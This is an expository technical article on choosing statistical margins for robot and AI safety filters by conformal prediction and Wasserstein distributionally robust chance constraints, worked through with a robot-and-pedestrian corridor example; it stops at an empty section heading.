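# Conformal and distributionally robust calibration of safety filters under distribution shift

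## What is a safety filter, and why does it need a statistical margin?

A safety filter checks each action a controller or AI system proposes, passes the action if it classifies it as safe, and otherwise blocks or replaces it. Roboticists place such filters between a planner and the motors. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes the same arrangement for generative AI, giving the example of a filter that amends an assistant's reply to specify a microwave-safe bowl. This arrangement is attractive because the safety argument concerns only the filter, so the planner or language model can remain a large neural network that nobody knows how to verify.

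The filter itself can be wrong, because it relies on a model of the robot, a prediction of what people nearby will do, or a learned score, and each of these is sometimes wrong. Designers therefore add a margin, which is extra clearance or a stricter threshold that allows for the filter's errors. A margin that is too small lets accidents through, and one that is too large keeps the robot from moving. Conformal prediction and distributionally robust chance constraints are two families of statistical methods for choosing a margin that is large enough with a stated probability. Both rely on recorded data, so the stated probability may not hold when deployment conditions no longer resemble the recordings.

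### Three forms of filter

A safety filter must check more than whether the next action causes a collision, because a car speeding toward a wall may already be unable to stop in time. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the constraint set, which contains every state that is not itself a failure, from a safe set, which contains only states from which some sequence of controls avoids failure indefinitely. In its example of a vehicle on a race track, the safe set shrinks away from the edges of the track as speed rises, since a faster vehicle needs more room to stop or turn. The paper divides a filter into a monitor that evaluates the proposed action, a fallback policy that keeps the system in the safe set, and a rule for intervening.

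One common design uses a control barrier function, a function h of the state x that is non-negative in the safe set and limits how fast the system may approach the edge. An action u is acceptable if

∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −γ h(x)

where f(x, u) is the rate at which the state changes under that action, ∇h is the gradient of h, and γ is a positive constant. The left-hand side is then the rate of change of h itself. Deep inside the safe set h is large, and the inequality lets the system move quickly towards the edge. At the edge h is zero, and h may not fall any further. In each control cycle the filter solves a small optimisation problem: among all actions that satisfy the inequality, find the one closest to the proposed action. If the proposed action already satisfies it, the filter returns that action unchanged. For many robots the problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve in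 real time.

The inequality presupposes that the designer knows f. Usually the designer has only an approximate model f̂, perhaps one learned from data. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, use a version with a margin r for model error:

∇h(x) · f̂(x, u) + γ h(x) ≥ ‖∇h(x)‖ r

If the true and modelled rates of change of the state differ by at most r, the error can lower the rate of change of h by at most ‖∇h(x)‖ r. An action that satisfies the stricter inequality under the model therefore satisfies the original one for the real system. If r = 0, the margin disappears and the filter treats the model as exact. The error bound needs to hold only along the path the system actually follows, which makes it possible to estimate r from recorded runs.

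Suppose a robot drives straight toward a stationary person, where h is the distance between them minus 0.5 m and γ is 1 per second. At a distance of 1.5 m, the inequality without a margin allows a speed of 1.0 m/s. With a margin of r = 0.3 m/s, it allows only 0.7 m/s, and the robot must stop 0.8 m from the person instead of 0.5 m.

Finding a valid barrier function is difficult for complicated systems. An alternative is to compute a safety value, which is the smallest clearance the system will have from now on if it acts as safely as it can. A positive value means that some course of action avoids failure. The classical method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, computes this value on a grid of states. This becomes impractical when the state has many dimensions, so researchers now train neural networks to approximate the value. The filter allows a proposed action if the action's learned value reaches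 a threshold ε, and otherwise switches to the policy that is safest according to the network.

The threshold acts as the margin here, and a fixed threshold is unreliable because the network's errors vary from place to place. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, tested a threshold of 0.1, on a scale from −7.5 to 27.5, in a simulated car. When the car behaved as it had in training, the safety value was at or below the threshold for an average of 1.2 of about 604 steps per run. Random disturbances to speed, steering or both raised the count to between 3.4 and 4.8 steps. Without the filter, the controller produced 15 to 20 such steps, so the filter still prevented most of them. However, these counts are based on the same learned value that the filter uses, and they don't measure collisions.

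A filter does not need an explicit description of the safe set if it has a backup policy, a controller kept in reserve to bring the system to safety. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) sets out the procedure in a common notation. At each update, the filter simulates the proposed controller for one short interval and the backup policy after that. If the simulated path stays safe and ends in a region where the backup policy can keep the system indefinitely, the filter lets the proposed controller run for that interval. Otherwise, it switches to the backup policy. A variant called gatekeeper simulates several switching times and picks the latest one that passes this test.

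Kim and colleagues attribute the over-caution of backup filters to their checking the backup manoeuvre rather than the proposed controller. The filter may take control from a driver who would have steered round an obstacle, because emergency braking from the same spot would fail. The simulation is also only as accurate as its model of disturbances. Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, therefore replace the single simulation with many random ones and count a run as a failure unless it stays safe by a specified margin.

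### A robot and a pedestrian

For example, a robot travelling along an office corridor might have to keep 0.5 m from a pedestrian. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) uses this distance to illustrate a collision constraint. The robot predicts where the pedestrian will be in one second and calculates the predicted clearance, which is the distance from that point to its own planned position. The filter subtracts the margin from the predicted clearance and stops the robot if the result is below 0.5 m. With a margin of 0.3 m, the robot continues if the predicted clearance is 0.9 m, which leaves 0.6 m, but stops if it is 0.7 m, which leaves 0.4 m.

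The rule works because the true distance can be smaller than the predicted distance by at most the error in the predicted position. If the pedestrian is within 0.3 m of the predicted point, a robot that the filter allowed to continue is still at least 0.5 m away. The filter can therefore fail only when the error exceeds the margin. Even then it may not fail, since the pedestrian may have veered away from the robot, so failures are at most as frequent as errors larger than the margin.

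This idealised example assumes that the robot stops instantly and counts as safe when stationary, even if somebody walks into it. A real robot needs time to brake, so its filter has to account for the braking distance.

### Assumed bounds and estimated ones

Industrial safety engineering traditionally sets safety distances by assuming a worst case. ISO 13855, as *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) applies it, requires a separation S = K·T + C between a hazard and the sensor boundary around it. K is a fixed approach speed, 1.6 m/s for a walking person, T is the total time the machine needs to stop, and C allows for how far a person can reach past the sensor before it reacts. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) does a similar calculation for a moving robot. With a person approaching at 1.6 m/s, a robot moving at 1.0 m/s, a reaction time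 of 0.2 s, braking at 2.0 m/s² and 0.33 m for intrusion and position errors, the required separation is 1.90 m. The person covers 1.12 m of that, more than half, while the robot reacts and stops.

Such a bound requires no data on pedestrians and covers any behaviour within the assumed limits. However, the robot treats everyone as if they were walking straight at it. In a corridor two metres wide, a robot that must keep 1.90 m away from people will hardly move when anyone is nearby.

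A worst-case bound also fails if its assumptions are wrong. A running person exceeds 1.6 m/s, and heat, payload, floor surface and wear all affect how quickly a robot stops. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* calculates that a 2.0 m separation between a robot and a person, which would satisfy the original requirement, is about 0.86 m too short under less favourable operating conditions. The model error in a barrier filter is even harder to bound in advance because it depends on where and how the system operates.

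An engineer can instead measure the errors by recording pedestrians in the corridor, running the predictor on the recordings and noting how far each prediction was from the truth. The recordings must be calibration data, meaning cases with known outcomes that were not used to train the predictor, because a predictor tends to do better on cases it has already seen. Lindemann and colleagues, for example, divided 4,500 simulated trajectories into 2,000 for training, 2,000 for calibration and 500 for testing. If 95 per cent of the recorded errors are below 0.3 m, 0.3 m is an obvious candidate for the margin.

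It is only a candidate, because the next hundred pedestrians may be less predictable than the last hundred. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues warn that data-driven bounds on model error are often heuristic and too small. What the engineer needs is a rule that leads from a finite sample to a probability about cases not yet seen. A chance constraint expresses the target, a requirement that a safety condition hold with at least a stated probability. For the robot it reads

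P(distance to the pedestrian ≥ 0.5 m at every step of the journey) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the tolerated probability of failure. In the filter, α becomes the miscoverage rate, the tolerated probability that the true error exceeds the margin. The words "at every step" matter, since a filter that is right 95 per cent of the time at each single step could fail on most long journeys.

Checking the constraint directly would require the probability distribution of pedestrian movements, which nobody knows. Even if it were known, the check would require a difficult integral over whole trajectories (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025, *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*). Practical methods instead check an easier condition, which implies the constraint if the calibration data represent what the robot will encounter.

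### Four ways in which deployment can differ

That proviso matters because of distribution shift, which is any difference between the process that produced the calibration data and the one encountered in deployment. Suppose the engineer recorded the corridor on weekday mornings and arrived at a margin of 0.3 m.

The situations themselves may change. On an open day the corridor fills with children, who were rare in the recordings and whose movements the predictor gets wrong more often. A child at a given place and speed behaves as before, but large errors become more frequent because there are more children. This is covariate shift, which Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) define in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* as a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the probability of each outcome for a given input the same. Their example is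 a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Fog, blurred cameras and unbalanced data collection can have the same effect. The old recordings remain useful under covariate shift because an engineer can give more weight to the few that show children.

Reweighting helps little when the relation between situation and outcome changes, which statisticians often call concept shift. Suppose a café opens halfway along the corridor, and people who used to walk straight on now turn left at its door. Before they turn, their positions and speeds look the same as in the old recordings. Those recordings contain few or no examples of people turning there, and reweighting cannot add any.

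The robot can also cause the change itself. Because its margin makes it stop early, regular users of the corridor learn that it always gives way and begin to cut across its path. This is policy-induced shift, or what Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, calls endogenous distribution shift. Lindemann and colleagues exclude it by assuming that the robot's actions do not alter the distribution of pedestrian movements. They consider this approximately true of a car that drives conservatively, but concede that a robot that comes too close to a pedestrian may break the assumption. The problem is circular because the margin affects the robot's behaviour, the behaviour affects the errors, and the errors determine the margin. The same feedback can occur without pedestrians, since a barrier filter with a larger r steers the system through different states, where the error of its model may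 be larger or smaller than in the calibration runs.

Finally, someone may choose the inputs in order to defeat the filter. For example, a teenager might walk straight ahead until the robot has committed to a maneuver, then jump sideways. Even if sudden sidesteps make up only one in a thousand recorded cases, that frequency doesn't predict how often they will happen once someone makes them on purpose. A limit on what the adversary can do, such as how far a person can jump in a second, still helps. This problem is common for filters on language models, because a user can rephrase a forbidden request until one version gets through.

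The two families of statistical methods make different assumptions about how future cases relate to past ones. Conformal prediction ranks the errors in the calibration data and sets the margin at a rank high enough that a new error exceeds it with probability at most α. This guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Distributionally robust chance constraints require the safety condition to hold with the stated probability under every distribution in an ambiguity set. This set typically contains all distributions within a chosen distance β, such as a Wasserstein distance, of a nominal distribution built from data or a simplified model.

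## How does conformal prediction turn past errors into a margin?

Conformal prediction treats the predictor as a black box and assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution. The engineer in the corridor can therefore apply it as easily to a neural network as to a rule that predicts everyone will keep walking straight. The filters described below all use a variant called split conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration data separate from the training data.

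### The procedure

The engineer begins by choosing a nonconformity score, a number that measures how wrong a prediction was. In the corridor, the obvious score is the distance in metres between the pedestrian's predicted and actual position after one second. The engineer computes this score for each of the n calibration cases, sorts the results, and takes the k-th smallest as the margin, where

k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

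and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With n = 99 pedestrians and α = 0.05, k is 0.95 × 100 = 95, so the margin is the 95th smallest error. Suppose the six largest errors in the sorted list are 0.28, 0.30, 0.34, 0.41, 0.55 and 0.90 m. The 95th smallest is 0.30 m, and four of the 99 pedestrians ended up further than that from their predicted positions. The margin would be the same if the largest error had been 9 m instead of 0.90 m, because the method limits how often the error exceeds the margin and not by how much.

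The formula uses n + 1 instead of n because the new case also has a place in the ranking. This matters most in small samples. With 20 recordings, the 19th smallest error is at least as large as 95 per cent of the recorded errors, but the probability that it covers a new error is only 19/21, or about 90 per cent. The formula gives k = 20, so the margin is the largest recorded error, which covers a new error with probability 20/21, or about 95 per cent.

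With 18 recordings, k is 19, but there is no 19th error, so the margin is infinite by convention. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) points out that the coverage guarantee is then trivially true. A filter with an infinite margin blocks everything. A finite margin requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases, which is 19 for a miscoverage rate α of 5 per cent and 999 for 0.1 per cent.

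Any score gives a valid margin if the engineer chooses it before looking at the calibration errors, but some scores give more useful margins than others. For several pedestrians, Lindemann and colleagues suggest using the largest of the individual prediction errors as the score, so that one margin covers everybody. The engineer could instead score only how far the prediction overstated the robot's clearance. This would ignore harmless errors, such as a pedestrian veering away, and would usually give a smaller margin. However, clearance depends on the robot's position, so the calibration recordings would have to include a robot that moves as the deployed one will. Scoring errors in the pedestrians' predicted positions avoids this requirement as long as pedestrians don't react to the robot.

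### Why the margin is large enough

The proof of coverage uses only the ranks of the errors. Let S₁ to S₉₉ be the calibration errors and S₁₀₀ the error for the next pedestrian, and assume for now that no two errors are equal.

1. Sort all 100 errors together and let R be the rank of S₁₀₀, so that R = 1 if it is the smallest and R = 100 if it is the largest.
2. **By exchangeability, S₁₀₀ is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so P(R = j) = 1/100 for every j.**
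3. S₁₀₀ is below the 95th smallest calibration error exactly when at most 94 calibration errors are smaller than S₁₀₀, which means that R ≤ 95.
4. The probability that the new error stays within the margin is therefore P(R ≤ 95) = 95/100.

Step 2, in bold, is the only one that uses exchangeability. If reordering the cases leaves their joint distribution unchanged, no case can be more likely than another to produce the largest error, or the second largest, and so on. The other steps are counting. For general n and α, with S₍ₖ₎ as the k-th smallest calibration error, the same argument gives

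P(Sₙ₊₁ ≤ S₍ₖ₎) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

Marques (2023) derives this exact value in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*. Since rounding up adds less than one to k, the coverage exceeds 1 − α by less than 1/(n + 1), so the margin is not wastefully large for a single prediction. Ties, such as those caused by a sensor that rounds positions to the nearest 10 cm, can push the coverage above this limit but never below 1 − α.

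The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) also interprets the method as a permutation test, which suggests a way to picture the proof. If the engineer shuffles 100 recordings and sets one aside as the "new" pedestrian, the chance that it is one of the five with the largest errors is 5 per cent, whatever those errors are. The recordings are not independent draws, because taking one out of the pile changes what is left, but they are exchangeable. Independent cases from a single distribution are always exchangeable, so exchangeability is the weaker requirement.

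The 0.30 m margin from the weekday recordings can still fail on an open day. If half of the children end up farther than that from their predicted positions, the margin covers only the other half, and recording another 10,000 weekday commuters would not help.

The engineer can also break exchangeability even if nothing in the corridor changes. This happens if the engineer trains the predictor on the calibration recordings, or tries twenty predictors on those 99 recordings and keeps the one with the smallest margin, since that predictor may have done well on those particular pedestrians by luck.

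The 95 per cent is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the margin from one set of 99 recordings may cover somewhat more or less than 95 per cent of later pedestrians.

### Whole trajectories instead of time steps

So far the robot has made one prediction about one pedestrian. On a real journey it makes a new prediction at every step, and the chance constraint requires all of them to be safe. Recording a single pedestrian for 99 steps does not give 99 exchangeable calibration cases. A pedestrian who has begun to drift away from the prediction at step 40 will probably still be off course at step 41, so large errors come in runs. Shuffling the steps would break up the runs and change the joint distribution. The pedestrian might also be unusually steady, in which case the 99 errors contain almost no information about anyone else.

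Whole trajectories can be exchangeable even though their steps are not. If the engineer records 99 different pedestrians under the same conditions, their order in the list does not matter, however closely the steps within each path depend on one another. The drawback is that 99 pedestrians recorded for 20 steps each count as 99 cases, not 1,980.

One way to cover a whole journey is to give each trajectory a single score, its largest error:

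S = max(e₁, e₂, …, e_T)

where eₜ is the error at step t and T is the number of steps. The margin is then the 95th smallest of the 99 largest errors. If a new pedestrian's largest error is within the margin, so are all the others, and the rank argument applies without any change.

The alternative is a union bound. The engineer calibrates a separate margin for each step with a miscoverage rate of α/T. By Boole's inequality, the probability that the error exceeds the margin in at least one step is at most the sum of these rates. For 20 steps and α = 0.05, each step has a miscoverage rate of 0.25 per cent, and the rates add up to 5 per cent.

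This needs far more data. With 99 recorded trajectories, the formula gives k = ⌈100 × 0.9975⌉ = 100, which exceeds 99, so the margin is infinite. A finite margin requires at least T/α − 1 trajectories, which is 399 here. With exactly 399, the margin at each step is the largest error recorded at that step. With one score per trajectory, 19 trajectories are enough for a finite margin, regardless of their length.

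The union bound also overestimates the risk when the same trajectories exceed the margin at many steps. Suppose 5 per cent of pedestrians exceed the margin at all 20 steps and the others never do. The bound adds 5 per cent 20 times and gives 100 per cent, although the probability of any failure during a journey is 5 per cent. Scoring each trajectory once avoids this repeated counting.

Predictions get less accurate further into the future, so the single largest error across all steps usually comes from the last few. Without adjustment, a margin based on that error makes the robot keep the same wide clearance from a pedestrian's predicted position an eighth of a second ahead as from the position predicted two and a half seconds ahead. The union bound gives each step its own margin, which can be small for the near future.

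The engineer can get the same flexibility from a trajectory score by dividing each error by a typical error for its step before taking the maximum. If typical errors are 0.05 m at the first step and 0.50 m at the twentieth, and the calibrated threshold for the scaled score is 2, the margins are 0.10 m and 1.00 m. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) replaces this rule of thumb with an optimisation that picks each step's weight to minimise the threshold. The engineer has to choose the weights using different trajectories from those used to set the margin, for the same reason that the predictor must not train on the calibration data.

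### How the threshold enters a filter

Lindemann and colleagues put the margin into a model predictive controller, which plans a sequence of control inputs by optimisation, applies the first one, and then plans again. Their design therefore has no separate filter. The condition that a filter would check is a constraint in the planning problem, so every plan the controller finds already satisfies it. For each step τ up to the planning horizon, the constraint is

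c(x_τ, Ŷ_τ) ≥ L · C_τ

where x_τ is the robot's planned position, Ŷ_τ is the predicted position of the pedestrians, and C_τ is the calibrated margin for that step. The function c is non-negative when the robot is safe, and L limits how much c can change per metre of prediction error. If c is the distance to a pedestrian minus 0.5 m, L equals 1, and the constraint is the rule from the corridor example.

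The margins come from a union bound over the T steps of the journey. Since the controller replans at every step, its safety proof uses only the margins for predictions one step ahead. If each of those predictions is off by no more than its margin, each position the robot moves to is safe. The margins for later steps are meant to keep the robot out of places from which it has no acceptable plan. The proof assumes that an acceptable plan exists at every step, so it does not cover a robot boxed in by a crowd.

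A simulation with three pedestrians used 2,000 calibration trajectories, 20 time steps of an eighth of a second, and α = 0.05, so each margin was the fifth-largest calibration error for its step. In 498 of 500 test trajectories (99.6 per cent), the error of every prediction made at the starting time stayed within its margin. The guarantee was 95 per cent, and a likely reason for the gap is that the union bound is conservative. Replanning also lowered the average value of the robot's objective, which penalises high speeds, from 414 to 367.1. Without replanning, the robot committed to one plan at the start and had to allow for the large errors of long-range predictions.

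A second experiment put a car at an intersection with four pedestrians in CARLA, a driving simulator. The team had 1,500 calibration trajectories, and each run lasted 60 steps of half a second. Because collecting data in CARLA is slow, they divided α by 30 instead of 60, which made each margin the second-largest calibration error rather than the largest. For each look-ahead time, they then used the smallest margin found at any point in the run. They also added slack variables, which let the planner breach the constraint when it could not find a plan that satisfied it.

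All three changes make the controller less cautious than the one in the proof, but the car broke the safety constraint in only one of 100 test runs. If the true failure rate were 5 per cent, 100 runs would produce at most one failure only about 4 per cent of the time. The test runs, not the theorem, therefore provide fairly good evidence that the modified controller fails less than 5 per cent of the time in this simulator. One-step predictions stayed within their margins 99.985 per cent of the time, slightly above the 99.83 per cent the calibration was meant to ensure.

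In *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments*, Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023) built a separate filter for a robot whose controller had already learned to navigate by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Every tenth of a second, a neural network predicts where the other agents will be over the next seven steps, and the system simulates the path the learned controller would take among them. A second network, the filter, then outputs control inputs that keep the robot as close to this path as it can while staying at least C + 0.5 m from each predicted position, where C is the conformal margin for that step. The robot carries out the first of these inputs, then repeats the process.

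The team generated 20,000 training trajectories for each of three scenarios, with two, four and six other agents, and used half to train the predictor and half to train the filter. Another 1,000 trajectories served as calibration data, with α = 0.01. In 1,000 test runs with four other agents, the filter had these effects on the learned controller and on a more cautious rule-based one:

| Controller | Collisions | Runs that timed out | Average time to goal |
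|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no filter | 49 | 14 | 7.5 s |
| Learned, with filter | 10 | 8 | 8.3 s |
| Rule-based, no filter | 3 | 27 | 8.7 s |
| Rule-based, with filter | 2 | 15 | 8.4 s |

For the learned controller, the filter prevented about four collisions in five and added 0.8 s to the average journey. For the rule-based controller, the change from three collisions to two is too small to mean much. The fall in timeouts is clearer, and welcome because safety filters often make robots slower. In a further 1,000 runs with the learned controller, the conformal margins contained 99 per cent of the agents' true positions. Margins based on a Gaussian model contained all of them, but the robot then took 10.05 s to reach its goal.

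Strawn and colleagues note that the remaining collisions, 10 in 1,000, match their risk tolerance of 1 per cent, but this match does not confirm the guarantee. Their formula divides α by the 80 steps of a typical run, giving a miscoverage rate of 0.0125 per cent per step. With 1,000 calibration trajectories, k is then 1,001, so the margin should be infinite. A finite margin would require at least 7,999 trajectories. The finite margins in the experiment must therefore come from a different rank or a different way of counting cases.

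The guarantee also assumes that the filter network always keeps the required distance. Training penalises breaches but doesn't rule them out. A filter that solves an optimisation problem while the robot runs can instead enforce the distance as a hard constraint. The team acknowledges that this makes the guarantee idealised. The drop from 49 collisions to 10 is good evidence that the filter helps in this simulator, but it doesn't establish a 1 per cent bound.

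Both designs assume that the calibration trajectories are drawn independently from the distribution the robot will meet, and both assume no policy-induced shift. The second assumption is doubtful in the reinforcement-learning experiment, because every other agent there runs a collision-avoidance policy. Strawn and colleagues checked for such a shift by grouping test trajectories by how close the agents came to one another. The prediction errors had nearly the same distribution in the three groups with closest approaches below 3.5 m, and a slightly different one in the more distant group, which contained fewer trajectories. This check is indirect because it compares close and distant encounters, not runs with and without the filter.

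Calibration can also cover errors in the model of the robot itself. Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, use it to choose the margin r in the barrier inequality. Their score for a trajectory is the largest difference between the true and modelled rates of change of the state at any moment from 0 to T:

s = sup ‖f(x(t), u(t)) − f̂(x(t), u(t))‖ over 0 ≤ t ≤ T

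They take the k-th smallest of these scores, call it q, and use it as r. With probability at least 1 − α, the model error on a new trajectory never exceeds q. The barrier inequality then holds for the real system at every moment, which implies

h(x(t)) ≥ h(x(0)) · e^(−γt)

A system that starts in the safe set, where h is non-negative, therefore stays there until time T. The trajectory score is essential because time is continuous in this design, and a union bound would have to divide α among infinitely many moments.

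In one of their simulations, a car with a target speed of 20 m/s follows another car moving at 15 m/s. To be safe, its gap must be at least the distance it covers in one second. With α = 0.05 and T = 5 s, the calibrated margin was 0.102. The filter with this margin kept the car safe in runs from 30 different starting states, whereas the same filter without a margin let the gap become too short. The comparison shows that the margin matters, but it is a weak test of the 95 per cent figure, because all 30 runs would succeed about one time in five even if the true failure rate were 5 per cent. Hsu and Tsukamoto do not report how many calibration trajectories they used or how often the model error stayed below q.

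In another simulation, a car travelling at 1 m/s had to steer round an obstacle with a radius of 2 m. With α = 0.1 and T = 10 s, the margin was 0.554. This is large for such a slow car and reflects a crude model, which represents velocity as a cubic polynomial of heading. The car avoided the obstacle with the margin but hit it without the margin. The score combines errors in velocity and turning rate, so the engineer's choice of units for each affects the score and the filter's behaviour. The barrier function was a neural network and might not satisfy the inequality everywhere. Hsu and Tsukamoto propose calibrating the size of such violations in the same way, which adds a second miscoverage rate to the guarantee.

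Their method needs noise-free recordings of the state's rate of change. It also requires the scores of the calibration trajectories and the new trajectory to be exchangeable, although the control inputs may differ between trajectories. The scores can be exchangeable if the same random process chooses the inputs in calibration and deployment, but Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues object that putting the new margin into the filter changes that process.

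## How does an ambiguity set turn samples into a margin?

The conformal guarantee requires exchangeable cases, so it does not cover differences between the recordings and deployment. In distributionally robust methods, the engineer specifies from the start how far the distribution may change.

### The robust constraint

The engineer begins with a nominal distribution P̂. This is often the empirical distribution, which gives each of the n recorded runs a probability of 1/n, but it can also be a model such as a Gaussian. The ambiguity set contains every distribution Q at a distance of at most β from P̂. The distributionally robust chance constraint is

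Q(safe) ≥ 1 − α for every Q in the ambiguity set

or, equivalently, the largest failure probability in the set is at most α. If the true distribution is somewhere in the set, the filter satisfies the ordinary chance constraint, and nobody needs to know which member is the true one. If it lies outside, the constraint guarantees nothing. With β = 0 the set contains only P̂, and the filter treats the recordings as exact.

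The choice of distance determines which changes the filter guards against. An older approach includes every distribution with a given mean and variance. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, object that such a set never shrinks to a single distribution, so the filter remains over-cautious however much data the engineer collects. Another approach uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes. Around raw recordings, this produces a set whose distributions can make a recorded near miss more frequent but cannot include a sidestep that nobody recorded. Gahlawat, Khatana and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Adaptive Covariance Steering*, add that this divergence cannot compare a discrete distribution with a continuous one. Pedestrians'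 positions are continuous and a list of recordings is discrete, so the set would never contain the true distribution. Wasserstein distances avoid both problems because they measure how far outcomes have moved.

### Average movement and largest movement

To compare two distributions, imagine a plan that turns P into Q by moving probability from one outcome to another. Each plan pairs every outcome ξ under P with the outcome ξ′ to which it moves. The 1-Wasserstein distance is the average movement under the most economical plan:

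W₁(P, Q) = min E‖ξ − ξ′‖

The ∞-Wasserstein distance is the largest single movement, under the plan that keeps this as small as possible:

W∞(P, Q) = min max ‖ξ − ξ′‖

Both formulas take the minimum over all plans, and for any plan the average distance cannot exceed the largest, so W₁ is never greater than W∞. The ∞-Wasserstein set is therefore smaller than the 1-Wasserstein set of the same radius.

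Suppose the engineer has 100 sampled runs and records the spare clearance of each, which is the smallest distance between robot and pedestrian during the run minus the required 0.5 m. A run fails if its spare clearance is zero or less. The five smallest values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m, and the rest are larger.

A 1-Wasserstein radius of 0.01 m allows an average movement of 1 cm per run, or 1 m in total over 100 runs. The failure probability rises most when all of this movement is applied to the runs closest to failure. Moving the four closest runs to zero spare clearance takes 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.0 m, which is the full amount allowed. The worst distribution in the set therefore has a failure probability of 4 per cent, although none of the recorded runs failed. With an ∞-Wasserstein radius of 0.01 m, no run may move by more than 1 cm, so the closest run keeps at least 9 cm of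 spare clearance and the worst failure probability is zero.

Blanchet and Murthy, and also Gao and Kleywegt, showed in 2016 that this greedy strategy always gives the worst case for the 1-Wasserstein distance. Chen and colleagues derive an exact test from that result. Let d₁ ≤ d₂ ≤ … be the sorted distances of the samples from failure, with a distance of zero for any sample that has already failed. For a positive radius, the robust constraint holds exactly when

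(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ)/n ≥ β, where m = αn

The left-hand side is the least movement, averaged over all samples, that makes a fraction α of them fail. The constraint holds if this is at least the budget. With α = 0.05, the five smallest distances add up to 1.5 m, so the left-hand side is 0.015 m and the constraint holds. With α = 0.03, the three smallest add up to 0.6 m, so the left-hand side is 0.006 m and the constraint is violated. To satisfy it, the filter must add a margin by keeping the robot about 13 cm further away in every run, which brings the sum of the three smallest distances to 1 m.

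Dividing both sides by α shows that the average distance from failure among the worst fraction α of samples must be at least β/α. For β = 0.01 m, this is 0.2 m at a tolerated risk of 5 per cent, 1 m at 1 per cent and 10 m at 0.1 per cent. The requirement grows because moving one run in a thousand by 10 m changes the average distance across all runs by only 1 cm. A radius that looks negligible can therefore stop a robot altogether when the tolerated risk is small. The ∞-Wasserstein set, by contrast, adds only β to the required clearance, whatever the value of α.

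The right choice of distance depends on the shift the engineer expects. If a sensor sits 1 cm out of place, every measured position is off by about 1 cm, and an ∞-Wasserstein radius of 1 cm describes the shift well. If a café opens and 2 per cent of pedestrians end up 0.5 m from where they would have been, the average movement is also 1 cm. A 1-Wasserstein set with a radius of 1 cm covers this change, but the ∞-Wasserstein radius might have to be as large as 0.5 m.

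### Conditional value-at-risk

The exact test takes little compute for one fixed action, but a filter has to search for an acceptable action. The chance constraint makes this search difficult because it counts failures, and the count jumps as the action varies and individual runs switch between safe and unsafe. The acceptable actions may also form separate regions. For example, a robot can pass a pedestrian on the left or on the right, but the average of those two actions leads straight into the pedestrian. Chen and colleagues' exact formulation for linear safety conditions needs a yes-or-no variable for each sample, and problems of this kind are NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves all of them efficiently.

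Most practical methods therefore replace the failure probability with conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). Let the loss L be the negative of the spare clearance, so that a positive loss means failure. The value-at-risk is the lowest level that the loss exceeds with probability at most α. CVaR is the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases. It is never lower than the value-at-risk, so if CVaR is at most zero, the probability of failure is at most α. In the example above, the worst five runs in 100 have an average loss of −0.3 m, so the condition holds at α = 0.05.

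CVaR is easier to handle because it is itself the solution of a simple minimisation:

CVaR(L) = min over s of { s + E[max(L − s, 0)]/α }

If the loss is a convex function of the action, the expression in braces is also convex, and the acceptable actions form a convex region. With n samples, the expectation becomes an average that can be expressed through linear inequalities for a solver.

This convenience makes the filter more cautious. Suppose one run in 100 ends in a full collision, with a spare clearance of −0.5 m, and the four next-worst runs have 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.15 m. Only 1 per cent of runs fail, well within a tolerance of 5 per cent, but the five values add up to −0.05 m, so CVaR is slightly positive and the filter rejects the action. Unlike a conformal margin, CVaR depends on how bad the worst failures are, which an engineer who cares about the severity of accidents may welcome.

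Chen and colleagues found that the CVaR approximation can give solutions far worse than the exact optimum, but *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (2026) proves that CVaR is exact for Wasserstein sets if the planner applies it to the distance from the collision set. The two results are consistent because this distance is zero for every failed run, however bad the failure. In the last example, the five distances then add up to 0.45 m instead of −0.05 m, and the action passes for any radius up to 0.0045 m. But replacing negative clearances with zero can make the constraint non-convex again, which is why the exact formulation needs its yes-or-no variables.

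The nominal distribution can be a prediction instead of a set of samples. For spacecraft flying close to asteroids and other small bodies, *Distributionally Robust Adaptive Iterative Covariance Steering for Small-Body Proximity Operations* (2026) predicts a Gaussian distribution of their position and velocity. It then requires CVaR to stay at or below zero for every distribution within a given radius of that prediction. The radius is a 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures root-mean-square movement instead of average movement. A second, adaptive controller supplies the radius.

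### Robust barrier functions

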